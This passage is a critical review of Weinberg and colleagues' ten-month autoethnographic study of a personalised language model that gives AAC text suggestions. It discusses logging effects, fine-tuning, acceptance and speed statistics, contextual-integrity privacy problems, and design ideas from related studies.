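The picture test uses the same logic as the blinded tests of facilitated communication. It can show that information came from the user, but not that the style did, so researchers need to use it alongside the other tests. Weinberg and colleagues studied a model personalised for one AAC user over a long period. They looked at agency, identity and privacy, which short laboratory tests can easily miss.

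These tests also demand effort from people for whom communication is already slow. Pal and colleagues' participant took three weeks to evaluate 30 replies. A "not how I'd say it" button would let people reject a suggestion and record the reason in one action during ordinary use.

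## A ten-month record of one AAC user with a personalised model

Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user, and his colleagues spent ten months studying his use of a personalised language model. Weinberg, who led the study, logged what he typed to people face to face, fine-tuned a model on it, and then used the model's suggestions in daily life. This method is called autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience and report it in the first person. A short trial can't show whether a device will pick up someone's sense of humour, or whether it will suggest a private joke in front of the wrong person.

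Weinberg lost his speech at 15. His first speech device had a monotone voice with a Mexican or Spanish accent, though he is Argentine, according to Tech Xplore's *Cornell Tech Student Transforms Assistive Communication* (2025). He now prefers to show people his phone screen, so his face can convey the tone.

### Seven months of logging

From November 2024 to May 2025, Weinberg typed his side of every conversation into an iPhone app he had modelled on Notes, the app he used before. He collected 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words, or about 168,000 words in all. They ranged from a request for bubble wrap in a workshop to a 377-word update at a lab meeting.

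He had hoped to store each conversation separately, but real conversations have no clear boundaries. In one evening at a bar he might discuss guitar chords, ask about a friend's father's health and argue about philosophy with someone else. Sorting these conversations as he went distracted him from the people he was with, so he settled for one thread a day. As a result, remarks meant for different listeners ended up in the same thread.

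Logging also changed what he said. Within two weeks he noticed he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. He once went back to Notes to complain about a neighbour, because he didn't want a record of it. With close friends he sometimes held back a joke because, as he put it, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me."

The log can't show how much he held back, because it contains only what he was willing to type into it. If he still had his old messages in Notes, he could check whether he swore less once logging began.

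### From messages to training examples

Training meant uploading the messages to OpenAI, so Weinberg first removed those he didn't want to disclose. A standard filter for offensive language then removed 269 messages, or 1.4% of the total. He was content to lose the swearing and dark humour, because he didn't trust a model to use them appropriately and could still type them himself. His own caution had already reduced the number of jokes before the filter removed more. Leaving this language for him to type was sensible, but it means the model learned from a more polite version of him.

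The team then cut each message after every word except the last, and trained the model to supply the rest. "Do we have bubble wrap?" becomes four examples:

| Text the model receives | Text it has to predict |
|---|---|
| Do | we have bubble wrap? |
| Do we | have bubble wrap? |
| Do we have | bubble wrap? |
| Do we have bubble | wrap? |

A message of N words gives N − 1 examples and N(N − 1)/2 words to predict. The bubble wrap question gives 10 words to predict, and the lab update gives 70,876 if the team treated it like the other messages. One long talk about research could therefore supply as much training data as about 7,000 short questions. This may be part of the reason the finished model was best at explaining his research.

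Weinberg compared several models by having them finish openings such as "my research is" and judging which sounded most like him. Gemma lost coherence after fine-tuning, and Llama's answers were too generic. He chose GPT-4.1-mini, partly because it handled his mixture of English and Spanish. Training it cost about $120.

The researchers deliberately overfitted the model, letting it learn the training messages very closely. It predicted 81.2% of the text correctly in those messages, but only 40.3% in the fifth of the data they had held back. If the loss figures from OpenAI's training service are the usual kind, they correspond to a perplexity of about 3 on the training messages and 133 on the held-back ones. The model had evidently memorised a good deal of its training data, which affects privacy as well as accuracy.

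### Three months of suggestions

From June to August 2025, the app offered a continuation nearly every time Weinberg finished a word. The suggested text appeared just after the cursor and vanished if he kept typing. He could accept all of it or only the beginning. For example, if he typed "I study how" and the app offered "people who use AAC tell jokes at work", he could accept the words up to "jokes" and finish the sentence himself.

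The model received only the unfinished message, without the other person's last remark or Weinberg's previous one, because the team had found no reliable way to mark where a conversation began.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages written | 6,564 |
| Messages in which he accepted a suggestion | 153 (2.3%) |
| Of those, messages in which he took all the words offered | 114 (75%) |
| Average number of words accepted, when he accepted any | 7.5 |
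| Most common number of words accepted | 1 |
| Largest number of words accepted | 55 |

In total, he accepted about 1,150 words from the model. If his messages were as long as they were in the logging phase, those words made up about 2% of what he said.

A low acceptance rate was partly inevitable, since nobody wants a new suggestion after every word, but the rate was much lower in some situations than in others. During a rushed two hours at an airport, he typed 134 words and rejected all 130 suggestions. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words in total.

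Weinberg and colleagues read the 114 full acceptances as evidence that the model's output aligned strongly with what he meant to say. But the figure excludes the 98% of messages in which he accepted nothing. A model that offered nonsense in 98 messages and one correct word in each of two others would score 100% on this measure. Accepting a whole suggestion is also weak evidence of alignment when the suggestion is a single word.

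Accepting a sentence also doesn't prove that he had meant to say it. When he was describing another study, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he hadn't intended to say but accepted because it was accurate and helpful. That might be a good outcome, but it is closer to persuasion than to prediction. Over time he noticed the suggestions pulling him towards familiar topics and vocabulary.

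Across 35 diary entries, he rated the helpfulness of the suggestions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 and his sense of control over his voice at 3.9. He wrote 98% of the words himself, which makes it easier to feel in control, so the control rating doesn't show how he would feel if he relied on the model more.

### Did it make him faster?

Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for his baseline without suggestions, an apparent gain of about a third. But speeds varied widely from one message to the next, with standard deviations of 70.8 and 28.1 respectively.

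A few long suggestions could account for much of this difference. If he typed five words in ten seconds and accepted 55 more with a tap, the message would count as 360 words a minute. Medians would therefore have been more informative than averages. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference could be anywhere from one word a minute slower to 22 faster.

Even a precisely measured difference wouldn't show that the model caused it. Weinberg chose when to accept a suggestion, and he often did so while explaining his research, a familiar topic that he may type quickly about even without suggestions. It is also unclear whether he wrote the baseline messages with suggestions switched off or ignored them. If they were on, reading them may have slowed him down and made the baseline look worse. The researchers call the improvement marginal and don't rest their conclusions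 on it.

Typing 1,150 words takes him about 37 minutes at his ordinary speed. That is roughly the most time the model could have saved him in three months, before subtracting the time he spent reading suggestions.

The model's help mattered more on some occasions than others. On a visit to a large technology company's research lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totalling 74 words, and felt that they helped him "shine". On the subway after an evening out, he put off answering a question about his research until the train reached a station and his phone could connect to the model. He waited a few seconds for a better answer, a delay that would lower his measured typing speed.

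### His own Spanish, and the missing comparison

The most convincing examples of personalisation involve switching between languages. Weinberg was telling a Venezuelan acquaintance about his work and typed "Mi research es". The model continued "en human computer interaction", and the rest of the message kept switching between English and Spanish. He typed 8 of its 25 words. He says he switches languages like this all the time, and that the message felt like something he and the model had written together.

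When he met two old classmates, the model offered Argentine slang such as "che boludo", a casual way of addressing a friend. This pleased him, though it supplied only 1.7% of what he said that day. To explain to a labmate what a knish was, he typed "knish is", and the model described a Jewish pastry "filled with stuff like potatoes". He thought the word "stuff" sounded like him.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from his own messages. A generic model can also use the word "knish" correctly and write casually. At an empanada shop, the model suggested "doradito" (nicely browned). He considered it exactly the word he would have used, but it appeared nowhere in his training data. GPT-4.1-mini must have learned it earlier, from other people's text. Training on his Spanish may have made the word more likely, or the original model might have suggested it anyway.

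Weinberg and colleagues didn't run a generic model alongside the personalised one in daily use. The study therefore can't show that fine-tuning produced better suggestions than GPT-4.1-mini would have if given a short written description of the user. Such a description would take little effort to write and wouldn't require seven months of logging.

The app could have settled this fairly easily by choosing at random each morning between the personalised model, the generic model with a description, and no suggestions. Weinberg would probably have guessed the setting on some days, but the comparison would still have been much fairer than the one he had, and it would also have tested the effect on speed.

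### Private details in the wrong setting

The model learned details of Weinberg's private life from the training data, along with his slang. When he began telling someone about his family history, the model completed the story correctly after a couple of words, using details he had mentioned only once or twice in that data. He found this impressive and invasive. The deliberate overfitting may have made such recall more likely.

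The model also suggested mentioning his religious background when he introduced himself to someone at an academic event and when he was chatting with a labmate about the weekend. He could ignore the suggestion, but the other person might already have seen it, because people often read his screen while he types so that they can reply sooner. Some mistook suggestions he had not yet accepted for his own words. He could prevent this by giving up the suggestions or by hiding the screen, which slowed the conversation.

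A friend told Weinberg, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." On average, Weinberg accepted a suggestion in only one message out of 43, so the friend was nearly always reading words Weinberg had typed himself. This is a real case of the suspicion that Zisk and Niemeijer warn about, and it shows that people can doubt whether someone wrote their own messages even when a model contributed very little to them.

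What went wrong is better described as a breach of norms about sharing information than as a loss of secrecy, because Weinberg had told people these things himself. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. For example, tenants give a landlord details of their finances without losing any privacy, but a friend who passes on details of someone's troubled marriage has broken a norm.

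Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves. Suppose Weinberg had once discussed his religion with a close friend:

| | The original conversation | The suggestion at the academic event |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Weinberg | Weinberg |
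| Type of information | Religious background | Religious background |
| Sender | Weinberg | The app |
| Recipient | A close friend | Someone he has just met |
| Transmission principle | He decides to mention it | It appears while he is typing |

Both columns contain the same information, so a filter that checked only for sensitive words would have to block it in both or allow it in both.

Weinberg and colleagues describe the theory slightly differently from Nissenbaum. They say it allows a remark to be reused in a new setting if the usefulness outweighs the violation. Nissenbaum doesn't treat privacy as something to trade for usefulness. In her account, a flow of information that fits the norms of its setting isn't a violation at all. The difference matters to designers because almost any personal detail could be useful to a model.

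The recording also affects other people's privacy. The app recorded only Weinberg's side of each conversation, but he sometimes talked about a neighbour or a friend's father, who hadn't agreed to appear in training data. During the three months of use, the app also sent nearly every unfinished message to a remote server.

Fine-tuning may make a model more likely to reveal personal information inappropriately, even when the training data looks harmless. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that used personal information too readily after fine-tuning for helpfulness. In one illustration, it mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The experiment gave models a store of facts about a user and measured how often they revealed ones that didn't suit the task. Weinberg's model learned its facts during training, so the comparison is loose, but running the same test before and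 after fine-tuning would be a sensible check for any personalised AAC system.

### When to suggest

Weinberg and colleagues want a personalised system to judge when a suggestion is welcome. They distinguish planned writing, when the user already knows the sentence, from exploratory writing, when the user is still working out what to say. Suggestions may help with exploratory writing, but they distract from planned writing, such as Weinberg's question at the airport, when he knew exactly what he wanted to ask.

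They propose detecting the difference from typing rhythm and pauses. This might work for Weinberg. For someone with a tremor or an unreliable switch, a pause may only mean that the next key was hard to reach, and the software would then offer help at the wrong time. A button that requests a suggestion would be more predictable, though it adds an extra action.

When to show personal suggestions also depends on who can see the screen. A system could hide them while the user is showing the phone to someone. This is less of a problem for people whose devices read out only the finished message, unless the listener is sitting beside them.

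### Which side of a person to show

A single model trained on everything Weinberg said could not distinguish how he spoke at the bar from how he spoke at the lab meeting. The paper recommends several smaller models, each reflecting a different side of the user and updated as they change. Teleki and colleagues, who include Weinberg, likewise argue that AAC users have no single stable identity to copy. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest separate modes for friends, job interviews and doctors. The mode for doctors would favour exact wording over personality. Neither the smaller models nor the separate modes have been tested with AAC users.

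In *SocializeChat*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version that draws on a user's written memories and adjusts the amount of personal detail to the listener. The user marks each conversation partner as average, familiar or very familiar. If a partner suggests a trip to the park, the reply for the least familiar partner says only that the user likes parks, while a reply for a closer one recalls fishing there with old friends.

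Sixteen older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments each used it for one conversation of about 15 minutes. Eleven stressed that suggestions should reflect how close the speaker is to the listener, and 11 rated the suggestions as mostly or perfectly matched to what they wanted to say. Nobody tried a version without the closeness setting, so the ratings can't show that the setting helped. Most participants gave their feedback through a supporter who paraphrased it.

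In Xiang and colleagues' example, the tool offers replies at all three levels at once. Someone who shows people the screen would therefore also show them the most personal reply.

Closeness is also too simple a rule. Weinberg welcomed the suggestion about Jewish food when talking to a labmate, but was uncomfortable when religion came up in small talk with a labmate. The relationship was the same, but the topic made one suggestion relevant and the other intrusive. A model that used the last few remarks would be more likely to tell these cases apart, but it would have to record what other people say.

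### Who adjusts the system

Weinberg could change almost any part of his system. He switched suggestions off on a camping trip with no signal, and he added his name and disability to the standing instructions, which improved the model's introductions. Few AAC users could make such changes themselves, so Weinberg and colleagues want controls that need no programming. These controls would let users choose how much the model writes and give it keywords to build on. The device might also occasionally prompt users with the question "Does this sound like you?"

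Every control takes effort to operate. Frisch and colleagues warn that designers are adding choices to interfaces that are already hard to use. Accepting part of a suggestion is easy with a fingertip, but someone who selects items with a switch might spend more time reaching the right word than the suggestion saves. For that person, a few settings chosen in advance may be more useful than fine control over each sentence.

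Frisch and colleagues also suggest that users review their own logs after weeks of real use, and rate how accurate each assisted message was and how much control they had over it. Researchers would learn things from these ratings that they can't learn by counting accepted words. But Weinberg's experience suggests that logging would make people more guarded. An "off the record" button might help, as would a log that stays on the device and that the user can delete. Weinberg did something similar when he went back to Notes to complain about his neighbour.

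### How far one user's experience goes

This single case shows that logging can change what a person says, and that a model trained on someone's own words can compromise their privacy. Some of this would have been very hard for an outsider to observe, since only Weinberg knew which jokes he hadn't made. But one case can't show how often such things happen, or whether most people would find the suggestions worth the trouble. Weinberg also designed the app, chose the model and rated the results, so both his enthusiasm and his worries come from someone with an unusual stake in the project.

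He differs from many AAC users in ways that affect the results. He reads fluently, has only a minor motor disability and types on a full keyboard. *Telling tales* cites a report that up to 90% of people born with complex communication needs struggle to become functionally literate. Someone who can't read easily might accept a suggestion without noticing that it reveals a family secret.

His baseline speed of 31 words a minute is about twice the usual rate for AAC with word prediction, so he had less to gain from suggestions, much like the phone typists in the study by Cai and colleagues. Typing the 1,150 words he accepted would have taken him 37 minutes, but it would take someone who scans at two words a minute more than nine hours. That person might accept far more suggestions, and would then face the problems of steering and authorship much more often than he did.

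But slow typists would also find it hardest to build such a model. Typing Weinberg's 168,000 words at two words a minute would take 1,400 hours, or between six and seven hours a day for seven months. They would need a method that learns from much less text, or from writing they already have, such as old emails.
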